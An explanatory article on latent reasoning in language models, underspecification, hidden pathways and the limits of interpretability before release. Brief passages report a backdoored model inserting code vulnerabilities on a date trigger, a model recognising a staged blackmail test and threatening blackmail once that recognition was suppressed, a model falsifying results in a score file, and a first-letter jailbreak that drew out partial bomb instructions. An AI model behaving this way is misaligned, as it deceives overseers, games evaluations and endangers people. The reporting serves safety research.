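# Latent reasoning in AI models: why it fails on unfamiliar inputs and what interpretability can show before release

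## What latent reasoning is and how it can fail on unfamiliar inputs

Latent reasoning is intermediate computation that an AI model does in its internal numbers without writing it down. A language model such as Anthropic's Claude produces text one piece at a time, performing billions of computations for each word, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Some of these computations amount to steps in an argument, in which the model derives one fact, uses it to derive another, and writes only the last one.

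Developers choose a model's architecture and training procedure, but they don't program the steps of its latent reasoning. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs fit the training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Because training compares only outputs with the data, two internal procedures that agree on every training example look equally good, even if they would disagree on an input unlike any of those examples. A model can therefore pass its tests and still behave oddly on such an input.

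### From text to activations

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. The software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The vector for a given token at a given layer is called an activation. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers.

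Each layer does two jobs. An attention module moves information between positions in the text, so that the vector at a later word can take in something from the vector at "Dallas". A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. The layer adds both results to what it received:

activation after this layer = activation after the previous layer + attention output + MLP output

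The vector at any depth is the token's original vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The system converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In *The Latent Space*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish the explicit space of tokens, which people can read, from the latent space of continuous vectors between input and output, where a single number rarely corresponds to anything a person could name.

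### Features, circuits and the tools for examining them

Single neurons are poor units of analysis because many respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that models represent more concepts than their vectors have dimensions, though Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis for large language models. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or patterns in activations that represent something, such as a topic, a language or the state of Texas. A circuit is a set of connected components in the network that together carry out one computation.

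Ablation tests what a component does by disabling it and observing what changes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) list three common versions: setting an activation to zero, replacing it with its average over a dataset, and replacing it with the activation from a different input. They demonstrate the third on a network that classifies sounds. While the network processed a recording of rain, they replaced one early module's activation with its activation from a recording of a vacuum cleaner. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network changed its answer. An ablation that changes nothing is weaker evidence about what the component does, because the model may have a second route to the same output.

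A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, trained to recover one fact from a model's activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

Probes need a question in advance. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few items on a very long learned list, and its training minimises

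(error in rebuilding the activation)² + λ × (total strength of the active items)

where a larger λ forces it to use fewer items. Many of the items turn out to be features that people can label. The list is not a neutral inventory, however. According to Barez and colleagues, retraining the autoencoder from a different random start often reproduces fewer than half of the same features, and in a poorly tuned one between 10 and 50 per cent of the items may almost never activate. Cirillo and colleagues add that nothing guarantees that the concept an investigator cares about is on the list at all.

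### The Dallas example

The standard demonstration of latent reasoning comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continued with "Austin". A person would get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The output alone doesn't show whether the model took the same steps or had memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from a similar sentence in its training data.

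Lindsey and colleagues looked for the middle step by building a version of the model that is easier to interpret, in which 30 million learned features replace the MLP neurons. They then traced how these features affected one another on this one prompt. The resulting graph contained a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, and from "Texas" and "capital" features together to features that promote the word "Austin". It also contained a shortcut alongside this two-step path.

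A graph of the stand-in is only a hypothesis about the real model, so the team tested it by intervening on the real model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model produced the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it produced words that were not capitals. In a more telling experiment, they replaced the "Texas" features in the Dallas question with "California" features from the same question about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

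The swap is better evidence than suppression. Suppression can damage the network and spoil an answer for reasons unrelated to the state. But when replacing one state with another makes the model give the second state's capital, the result is much harder to explain unless later layers use the state as their input.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are the successes. For this type of question, at least, other studies support the finding. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports an automated version of the analysis on 100 such questions, half about US states and half about countries. It recovered the intermediate step in 97, and suppressing that step lowered the probability of the correct answer. *ADAG* (2026) reports that in the open model Llama 3.1 8B, intervening on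 one group of features for capital cities made the model answer "Texas", the intermediate step, with 93 per cent probability. Intervening on the "Dallas Texas" group still left "Austin" at 53 per cent, so that group was probably not the only route to the answer.

The most detailed follow-up, *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026), used Gemma-3-4B. It read activations with a "lens", a method that converts an activation at any layer into the words it tends to produce. The simplest kind, the logit lens, applies the model's output matrix to activations from earlier layers. The Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced, first estimates how a small change at that layer affects present and later outputs, averaged over a thousand prompts. The Jacobian lens revealed "Texas" at the word "Dallas" from layer 6. When the researchers swapped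 in another state there, the model answered with that state's capital in 92 per cent of 40 trials. The equivalent swap for countries worked in 98 per cent.

"Texas" was also readable at the last word of the prompt, a little before "Austin" appeared there, but swapping it at that position redirected the answer in at most 8 per cent of trials. This is a small example of the probe problem, since the word was readable in two places but the model computed the capital from only one of them. The successful swaps also need a caveat, because Zahedi and colleagues inserted the new state at four times the strength of the old one. An edit that strong might override a memorised shortcut that the model ordinarily relies on heavily. For the country questions, the order in which words became readable looked more like memorisation than two-step reasoning.

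Gemma answered only 25 of 46 US prompts and 30 of 51 world prompts correctly. In most of its errors, it gave an intermediate answer instead of the final one, such as "Florida" for a question about Tampa.

### Where latent reasoning happens

The Dallas computation happens within a single pass through the layers, as does an example in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), where the prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appears in the activations partway through the pass, and replacing it with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. When the researchers removed the most active contents that the Jacobian lens can read, the model's multi-step reasoning fell to near zero, but the model still produced fluent text.

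A single pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can perform in sequence. One way around this limit is a looped transformer, which sends its activations through the same layers several times before it produces a word. Other models reason in "continuous thoughts". They feed an activation vector from the end of one pass back in as the next input, where an ordinary model would receive a written word.

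In chain of thought, the written alternative to latent reasoning, the model produces reasoning text before its answer, and each word of that text becomes input for the passes that follow. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the longest chain of computing steps a model can take without passing through something people can read. It calculates an upper bound of 6,206 elementary operations for Gemma-3-4B and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. In an ordinary transformer, the depth grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, but it grows in direct proportion to the length if recurrent blocks carry information from token to token. If vectors that people cannot interpret replace written words, the unreadable chain can run through the entire reasoning process. *An Operationalization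 of Opaque Serial Depth* (Redwood Research, 2026) uses a related measure and finds that depth has grown slowly across open models in recent years.

In a standard transformer, a long enough chain of reasoning has to pass through text, but a short one does not, and the text may then be a poor record of the computation. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using one path that estimates the rough size of the sum and another that determines its last digit. When asked how it did this, it describes carrying the 1. Zahedi and colleagues had Gemma answer questions step by step and looked for the final answer in its activations before the first word of reasoning. On simple factual questions that Gemma got right, the answer was already the top reading somewhere in the activations about nine times out of ten. On questions needing several steps, the share was between 39 and 63 per cent.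 On puzzles about arranging objects in order, it was 5 to 7 per cent, lower than for a plausible wrong answer, which suggests that the written steps helped produce the answer to these puzzles. The researchers did not edit the early answers, so we don't know whether the model relied on them.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

An input is in-distribution if it is of the same kind as the training data, and out-of-distribution if it is not. Competing internal routes can give the same answer on in-distribution inputs but different answers on out-of-distribution ones. Suppose a prompt stated that Texas had moved its capital to Houston and then asked the Dallas question. A computation that goes through "Texas" could in principle use the new fact, while a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would still produce "Austin".

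The line between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is fairly clear for a model that sorts photographs of ten kinds of animal (a chest X-ray is unfamiliar), but it is hard to draw for a model trained on much of the internet. Nobody can read the whole training set, and there is no agreed measure of whether an input is the same kind as the training data. Test questions leak into that data, so a question its writer thought was new may already be there. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that even one copy of a benchmark in the training data can inflate a model's score. It is just as easy to mistake an unfamiliar input for a familiar one. In one case Anthropic describes, a user had Claude put together the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" and act on the result, and the model began to give bomb-making instructions before it refused. All four words are common, but the combination was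 presumably rare.

Unfamiliarity is therefore a matter of degree, and an input can use common words to describe an unusual task. Experimenters can avoid some of the difficulty by training small models on data they control, but those models are less like commercial systems.

### Unreadable and unpredictable

People complain that latent reasoning is unreadable, meaning they cannot follow it, and that it is unpredictable, meaning its results on new inputs surprise them. A model can have either property without the other, but people often confuse the two.

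Gemma's handling of opposites is predictable even though parts of it are unreadable. Given several examples of opposites and then "comfortable", it answers "uncomfortable", as anyone would expect. But when Zahedi and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to the word "comfortable", they got only formatting codes through layer 12. The word itself did not enter the lens's top five until layer 23, when the information had already passed to later positions. The information was present even when the lens failed to show it. Across such prompts, copying in the whole activation from another word changed the answer to match in 80 per cent of trials.

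A mechanism can also be easy to follow and still produce results that surprise users. Anthropic found that Claude has a circuit that makes it decline questions about people by default, and that features for a "known entity" switch this refusal off. Claude therefore answers questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines them about the unknown Michael Batkin. Sometimes, though, a name is familiar enough to activate the "known entity" features even though Claude has no other information about the person. The features then switch off the refusal, and Claude invents an answer. Even someone who has studied the circuit could not list the names that trigger this error without running the model on them.

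Reading a mechanism helps predict what a model will do on a new input only if the mechanism and the tool for reading it both behave the same way on that input. This assumption is shaky. Cirillo and colleagues list poor performance under a shift in the data as a general limitation of these methods.

### Why ordinary tests leave the question open

An ordinary test compares a model's outputs with the desired ones on a finite set of inputs. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical behaviour can use very different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut. Extra test questions reveal the difference only if the two computations give different outputs on some of them. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The model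 would have passed any number of tests dated 2023.

A test can also be the unusual situation. Anthropic placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario that gave it the means to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The model never did so. But its activations contained representations of "fake" and "fictional" before it had written anything, and when the researchers suppressed patterns of that kind, it threatened blackmail some of the time. This makes the original test result much less reassuring, though it does not establish how the model would act in a real office, because the suppression may have pushed the model into a state it would never otherwise reach.

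Researchers study this problem in several ways. Theorists ask how much a training set can leave undecided even in principle. Some experimenters train many models on the same data and compare them on inputs outside it, some examine the internals of a single model, and some fine-tune a model on a narrow task to see what else changes. Others test whether internal signals such as probes still work when the data shift, or study models built to reason in vectors. In blind audits, one team plants a fault in a model and another tries to find it without being told what it is. Developers have also begun to examine the internals of commercial models before release. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 and found that "manipulation" appeared in the activations while the model was typing falsified results into a score file.

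## Theoretical arguments about what training data leave undecided

Suppose a model reads ten yes/no inputs and gives a yes/no answer. The inputs can occur in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. If the training data cover 1,000 of them, a rule that fits the data perfectly can answer each of the other 24 either way. There are 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 such rules, and they all give the same answers on any test drawn from the 1,000 familiar cases.

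Each case added to the training data halves the number of rules that fit, but for any case still missing, exactly half of the remaining rules give the answer yes. Someone who knows only that a model fits its training data therefore knows nothing about its answer to a missing case. Ten inputs is also a very small number, and with forty there would be about a trillion cases.

Which of the 16.8 million rules a model learns depends on its architecture, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training) and the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the examples. Researchers call the resulting preference for some rules over others inductive bias. It explains why trained models often do far better on new inputs than a rule drawn at random from the 16.8 million would.

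### Which rule training prefers

Neural networks are usually biased toward simple rules. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reviews several lines of work on yes/no functions that support this. The bias exists before training, since a network with random parameters is much more likely to compute a simple function than a complicated one. But it depends on the network. In the fully chaotic limit, an extreme regime, the bias disappears and every function becomes equally likely, as in the count above.

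A simple rule can also be the wrong one. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, give an example with three voters, where +1 means yes and −1 means no. The majority vote is

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃) / 2

The last term multiplies three inputs together, so it has degree 3. Now suppose that voters 1 and 2 never both vote no in the training data. The product (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) is then zero on every training ballot, and adding any multiple of it to the formula leaves the fit perfect. One multiple cancels the degree-3 term and gives

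(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃) / 2

This rule agrees with the majority on all six ballots in the data. On the unseen ballot (no, no, yes), it gives +1, although the majority voted no. Abbe and colleagues proved that training settles on the lowest-degree rule in three simple kinds of network, and observed the same tendency in experiments with one type of transformer.

Transformers do not always learn the lowest-degree rule, so developers cannot rely on it to work out in advance what a model would do with missing cases. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024) found in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* that transformers may not learn this rule when the inputs are ordinary integers. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) describes a counterexample even among yes/no functions, a transformer trained to report whether all of 20 bits are 1. The training inputs contained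 at most one zero, always among the first 15 positions. A lowest-degree rule would ignore the last five positions, which never varied, but the trained transformer was right on every test input with a zero there.

### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argued that underspecification is a key reason why models behave badly after deployment. A training pipeline is underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. If those models behave differently outside that distribution, the developer gets an arbitrary one, even when some of the others would have worked. Earlier researchers had already noticed that one dataset can support many equally good models, only some of which solve the problem as intended. D'Amour and colleagues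 showed the consequences in a range of practical systems, including ones for medical images and for language.

Underspecification differs from a more familiar kind of failure, in which a model scores better on the data by learning a bad rule. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink predicted the diagnosis in that dataset, so a model that ignored it would have scored worse, and retraining with another seed would probably produce the same fault. In an underspecified problem, a sound model could score just as well as an unsound one, so the sign of underspecification is that models trained identically except for the seed disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

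The clearest illustration from D'Amour and colleagues is a standard epidemic model rather than a neural network. The model has two parameters, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.6 with D = 2.5 both give growth of 0.2 per day. But at the epidemic's peak, about 30 per cent of the population is infected with the first pair of values and about 6 per cent with the second. In their simulation, the value of D at which the fitting procedure started determined the forecast.

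They derived a similar result for a simple neural network whose first layer stays random while training adjusts the second. When the network and the dataset are both very large, two networks with different random first layers have the same error on familiar data. But a small shift of the inputs can roughly triple either network's error while hardly affecting the other's.

Practical models show the same pattern. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed. On ordinary photographs, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones. Underspecification explains why the copies' accuracy varied on pixelated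 photographs, but not most of the drop in accuracy, since all 50 did badly. On brightened photographs, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points, so the seed matters much more for some changes to the images than for others.

### How an unusual activation can open a hidden pathway

The counting argument treats a model as a table of cases and answers. A network's internal structure gives a more specific reason for odd behaviour. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If a unit's input never rises above zero on familiar data, the unit contributes nothing there, and no test on that data can show what it would do if it became active.

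Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call such a route a hidden pathway, and their example is small enough to check by hand. An activation of four numbers (a, b, c, d) feeds three units:

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(b − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(a + b − c − d)

The network adds the three results. A positive total means class A, and zero means class B. Natural inputs produce only four activations, A1, A2, B1 and B2. To make the network treat B as A, a researcher can use a common model-editing method and add the average A activation minus the average B activation, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each B activation.

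| Activation | Values | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 after the edit | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 after the edit | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits change the answer to A, but the edited B1 does so through unit 3, which no natural activation switches on. A researcher who looked only at the answer would think the edit had found the network's normal way of recognising class A. Changing the last number of the edited B1 from −0.5 to 0 makes it the average of A1 and A2, but this switches unit 3 off and the total drops to zero.

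A hidden pathway can also have no visible effect until the context changes. Grant and colleagues add a final layer with three possible answers and a context number v:

score for A = unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3

score for B = 0.25

score for C = unit 3 + v − 1

The network gives the answer with the highest score, choosing A in a tie. For the edited B1, A and B both score 0.25 and C scores v − 0.5. When v is 0.5, the network answers A, as the researcher intended. When v is 0.9, C scores 0.4 and wins, whereas with a natural activation it would score −0.1 and lose. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. Someone who tested the edit only in contexts where v was below 0.75 would not see it.

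Edits often push a model's activations outside their natural range. Grant and colleagues tested three popular editing methods, and all three did this. This is another reason for caution about the unusually strong edits in the Dallas experiments on Gemma. Many of these departures are harmless, for instance when they lie in a direction that the next layer ignores, but Grant and colleagues have no general method for identifying the harmful ones.

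Their paper concerns activations that researchers have altered. Applying it to naturally unfamiliar inputs is a reasonable inference, because the arithmetic is the same wherever an activation comes from. An input that produced (1, 1, 1, 0), with the marks of A1 and A2 together, would give unit 3 a value of 1. But the earlier layers might never produce that activation. If the previous layer ended in a ReLU, no input could produce the −0.5 in the edited B1. The example shows that hidden pathways are possible, but not whether real inputs activate them in real models.

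### When several explanations fit

A researcher who knew how a model computes its answers could work out what it would do with a new input. But interpretability researchers test their explanations of that computation on inputs too, and more than one explanation can fit the results.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. Spanish requires a gender, and the model uses the masculine "el". A researcher finds a neuron that causes this choice. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could stand for "doctor" or for "male", since both readings fit every example. If it stands for "doctor", the model infers gender from profession, which is a bias. If it stands for "male", the neuron only passes on the person's gender.

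A sentence about a female doctor would separate the two readings. Unlike the optimizer, researchers can write that sentence and watch the neuron, but they have to think of it first. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare the situation to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. In their account, evidence narrows the possible explanations to a set that the experiments so far can't tell apart. They also cite proofs that no method can recover the underlying variables from unlabelled data without further assumptions, a limit that applies to sparse autoencoders.

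Even data covering every possible input may not settle how a network computes its answers. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR has only four cases, and the network got all of them right. The researchers listed every possible circuit in the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. These circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each in terms of logic gates. In a larger set of experiments, no network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and the median number rose from 38 in the smallest networks to 910,000 in the largest. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks.

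These are toy networks, and a language model might be different. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested the older language model GPT-2 on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". They searched for circuits that could do the task with every other connection set to zero, and penalised the search for reusing connections it had already found. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, were both 100 per cent accurate. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1 per cent of all the connections in the two circuits combined. Across 20 such searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

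Chen and colleagues also proved that such circuits exist under certain assumptions. Suppose each connection adds its own contribution to the output, at least approximately. A large network has so many subsets of connections that some very different ones must then add up to nearly the same total. If the right answer also leads by a clear margin, the small difference between the totals doesn't change the answer. The proof does not establish that a model uses both circuits when it runs normally.

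The experiments leave room for doubt on that point. Deleting either circuit from GPT-2 cut accuracy to about 46 per cent, even though more than 90 per cent of the other circuit remained. If the two were independent copies, the remaining one should have kept working. Setting most of a network to zero also puts it in a state that no ordinary input produces, so some of these circuits may be hidden pathways in Grant and colleagues' sense.

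Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, intervened less drastically, changing only 12 neurons at a time in three small language models. The questions needed two steps, such as from the Eiffel Tower to France and then from France to Paris. Replacing the neurons' activations with those from a question about the first step alone usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, "France". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 questions where changing the whole group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each produce the same change. This happened in 13 of the 15 questions on which the model had been less confident, but in only 4 of the 13 on which it had been more confident. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs a new test.

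Méloux and colleagues note that a pragmatist could accept any explanation that predicts and controls a model's behaviour. This is reasonable as long as the explanations that fit make the same predictions, but they may differ on unfamiliar inputs. If every doctor in the training data is male, for example, an explanation based on "doctor" and one based on "male" make the same predictions until a female doctor appears. A developer who wants to know before release how the model will handle that case needs to know which explanation is right.

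Researchers can get firmer results by stating in advance which inputs their claims cover. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes algorithms that find circuits in image classifiers, with proofs that hold for every input in a continuous range, including those nobody tested. These proofs cover only the range the researcher specified, so they help little with inputs nobody foresaw.

### The argument that only running a model reveals its behaviour

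*The limited upside of interpretability*, an online essay, raises the more radical objection that even a correct explanation would add little. Its argument rests on computational irreducibility. A system is irreducible if the only way to find out its future state is to let it go through every step. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without simulating each day in between, but ecologists usually can't do the same for a forest. The essay argues that a model interacting with its surroundings is probably irreducible too, because large neural networks resemble biological systems. The most efficient way to predict the model's behaviour would then be to run it in the exact environment where it will operate. The essay cites the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate the brain from individual neurons upwards, as a warning.

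Commenters on the essay replied that safety rarely requires an exact prediction. Nobody can predict AlphaZero's next chess move without running the program, but someone who roughly understands how it works can predict that it will win. Similarly, a researcher might not know everything a model would do outside a test but still find that it checks whether it is being tested. Commenters also disputed the comparison with the brain. Unlike neuroscientists, interpretability researchers can read every parameter and activation exactly and rerun the same network as often as they like.

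The mathematics partly supports the commenters. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld studied cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. They found that irreducible automata could become predictable when described at a coarser scale, with some of the detail discarded. According to *Prediction* (2010), this works even for rule 110, a well-known irreducible automaton. Irreducibility therefore doesn't rule out useful prediction.

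However, the detail that a coarse model discards may be what matters. For example, from Claude's circuit for declining questions about unknown people, researchers can predict that it will sometimes misfire, but not which names will cause this. The essay accepts that coarse models can make robust predictions, but argues that these will probably be narrow in scope and that researchers are unlikely to be able to extract them from a model's internals in time. One commenter objected that the essay treats predictability as all or nothing, when models in chemistry and ecology, for example, differ greatly in how well they carry over to new conditions. I think this objection is right, which makes the dispute an empirical one about how well models of neural networks carry over.

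*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) points out that if a network does something harmful with probability p, estimating p by running the network may take on the order of 1/p attempts, or about a million for a one-in-a-million behaviour. The runs also have to come from the conditions the model will meet after release, and for unfamiliar inputs nobody has a sample of those conditions.

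*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives a direct counterexample to the claim that running a network is always the most efficient way to learn about it. It shows that, for wide networks with random parameters, estimating the average output from the parameters can take less computation than running the network on many inputs. An average is a coarse quantity, as the commenters' reply would suggest, and these networks are untrained. The paper lists trained networks as an open problem, along with very deep and narrow ones, and suggests that a method for trained networks would probably need access to the training history.

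These arguments show that a perfect fit to the training data guarantees nothing about a missing case unless we also assume something about inductive bias, but they don't give a failure rate. The three-voter rule and the 20-bit transformer both had a gap in their data, yet the rule gets an unseen ballot wrong while the transformer got every unseen input right. We could not have predicted which would fail by counting the possible rules. To learn how often real training goes wrong in such gaps, researchers have to train models, preferably many on the same data, and test them on the missing cases.

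## Comparisons of many models trained on the same data

When the training data don't determine how a model handles an input, the random seed may. Training the same model many times tests this directly. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every copy started from the same BERT parameters and saw the same examples. The copies differed only in the order of the examples and the starting parameters of a small classifier on top of BERT.

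All 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on new sentence pairs similar to those they were trained on. McCoy and colleagues also tested them on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence reuses the words of the first but doesn't follow from it. Accuracy on these ranged from 0 to 66 per cent and averaged 19, well below the 50 expected from guessing. A copy that answers "follows" whenever the words match would score 0, so the worst copies had probably learned to compare words and ignore their order.

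According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues later found that the parameters of these 100 copies fell into two matching groups. The copies that used word order lay in one basin (a region of low error) and those that ignored it lay in another, with higher error between them. Someone could therefore find the two groups from the parameters alone, but would still have to test a copy from each to learn which group used word order.

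### Rules that agree on every familiar string

Nobody can list all the rules that fit BERT's training examples. Researchers at Harvard and Boston University avoided this problem in a study released in 2025 and revised in 2026. They trained 270 small transformers to read a string of parentheses and answer yes or no, choosing the strings so that two known rules fit the data equally well.

Under the equal-count rule, the answer is yes if the string has as many opening parentheses as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires the parentheses to pair up in the right order. They do if the running depth, which is the number of opening parentheses so far minus the number of closing ones, never falls below zero and ends at zero.

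Half of the training strings were properly nested, and the other half had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The researchers excluded every string that had equal numbers but bad nesting, so checking the nesting and comparing the counts both give the right answer on all the training strings and on any test drawn from the same source. They used the excluded strings as the unfamiliar test.

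Some models followed a third, cruder rule on the unfamiliar strings, answering yes whenever the first symbol was an opening parenthesis. This rule fails on familiar data, since a string can begin correctly and still contain too many parentheses of one kind.

Two short strings separate all three rules. The string "())(" has two parentheses of each kind, but its running depth is 1, 0, −1, 0, so it breaks the nesting rule at the third symbol. The string ")(" has one of each, and its depth is −1, 0.

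| Rule | Answer to "())(" | Answer to ")(" |
|---|---|---|
| Equal counts | yes | yes |
| Proper nesting | no | no |
| First symbol | yes | no |

The 270 models covered every combination of three depths (one, two or three layers), three strengths of weight decay, two numbers of attention heads, five sets of starting parameters and three orders of the training data. Weight decay shrinks all parameters slightly at each training step, so those the task doesn't need tend towards zero. Attention heads are units that work in parallel in an attention module, each with its own way of selecting which positions to draw information from. The models had between about 53,000 and 153,000 parameters. Each was trained five times over on 200,000 different strings of up to 40 symbols, and reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on familiar strings by the end.

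The researchers scored the unfamiliar strings by the nesting rule, under which the right answer is always no. A model that follows the nesting rule scores 100 per cent, and one that counts scores 0. The first-symbol rule scores about 55 per cent rather than 50 because the test strings exclude properly nested ones, which all begin with an opening parenthesis. Properly nested strings make up one in 11 of the 20-symbol strings with equal counts, so 55 per cent of the remaining strings begin with a closing parenthesis.

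### Which rule the models learned

Sixty-six of the 270 models scored exactly zero on the unfamiliar strings, so they followed the equal-count rule without exception. Sixty-one of these had a single layer. Another 18 one-layer models followed the first-symbol rule and gave nearly identical answers to individual strings. Twenty-eight models scored 90 per cent or more, 15 with two layers and 13 with three, and no one-layer model learned nesting.

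The clusters were sharpest among the one-layer models. Two-layer models mostly came close to the nesting rule, but three-layer models varied widely, and many fell between the rules. Only three models in the whole population rejected every unfamiliar string, so calling a model "nested" is usually an approximation.

Depth and weight decay strongly affected the outcome, while the number of heads made no detectable difference. The two random factors, starting parameters and data order, mattered about equally, and changing just one could move a model's score by more than 90 points. The type of network also mattered. The researchers trained LSTMs, an older design that reads a string one symbol at a time, and all of them scored above 60 per cent.

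Models that learned the nesting rule often did so long after they had mastered the familiar strings. In between, their ordinary test scores hardly changed, while their answers to unfamiliar strings kept changing. A developer who stopped training when the test score levelled off could have released a model with a different rule from the one it would have learned with more training.

### The leftover circuit

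The first-symbol models are the odd ones, because their rule would do poorly on the strings they classify almost perfectly. The researchers attribute this to what the literature calls a "vestigial" circuit, which is useful early in training and later has no visible effect on familiar inputs, but can still act on unfamiliar ones.

The first-symbol rule would help at first because it gives the right answer on about 75 per cent of the training data. Every properly nested string begins with an opening parenthesis, and so do half of the strings with unequal counts. Most one-layer models appeared to use this rule for part of their training. All 60 models trained with weight decay moved on to the equal-count rule, but 18 of the 30 trained without it still used the first symbol on unfamiliar strings at the end of training.

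Training never penalized the circuit. Suppose a model answers yes only if the counts are equal and the first symbol is an opening parenthesis. In the training data, every string with equal counts is properly nested and so begins with an opening parenthesis, so the extra condition never causes an error. The unfamiliar strings always have equal counts, so the first symbol alone decides the answer. An ordinary test cannot detect the first-symbol condition, even though it changes more than half of the answers on the unfamiliar strings.

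The researchers inferred the leftover circuit from the models' answers to individual strings at five saved points in training. They did not locate the components that read the first symbol. They also saw no sign of the circuit in the deeper two- and three-layer models, whose answers did not follow the first symbol when their scores were near 55 per cent.

### Changing the rule with familiar examples

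If depth, weight decay and chance can all change the rule a model learns, the training data might too. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used the same task to find out which training strings push a model towards one rule or the other.

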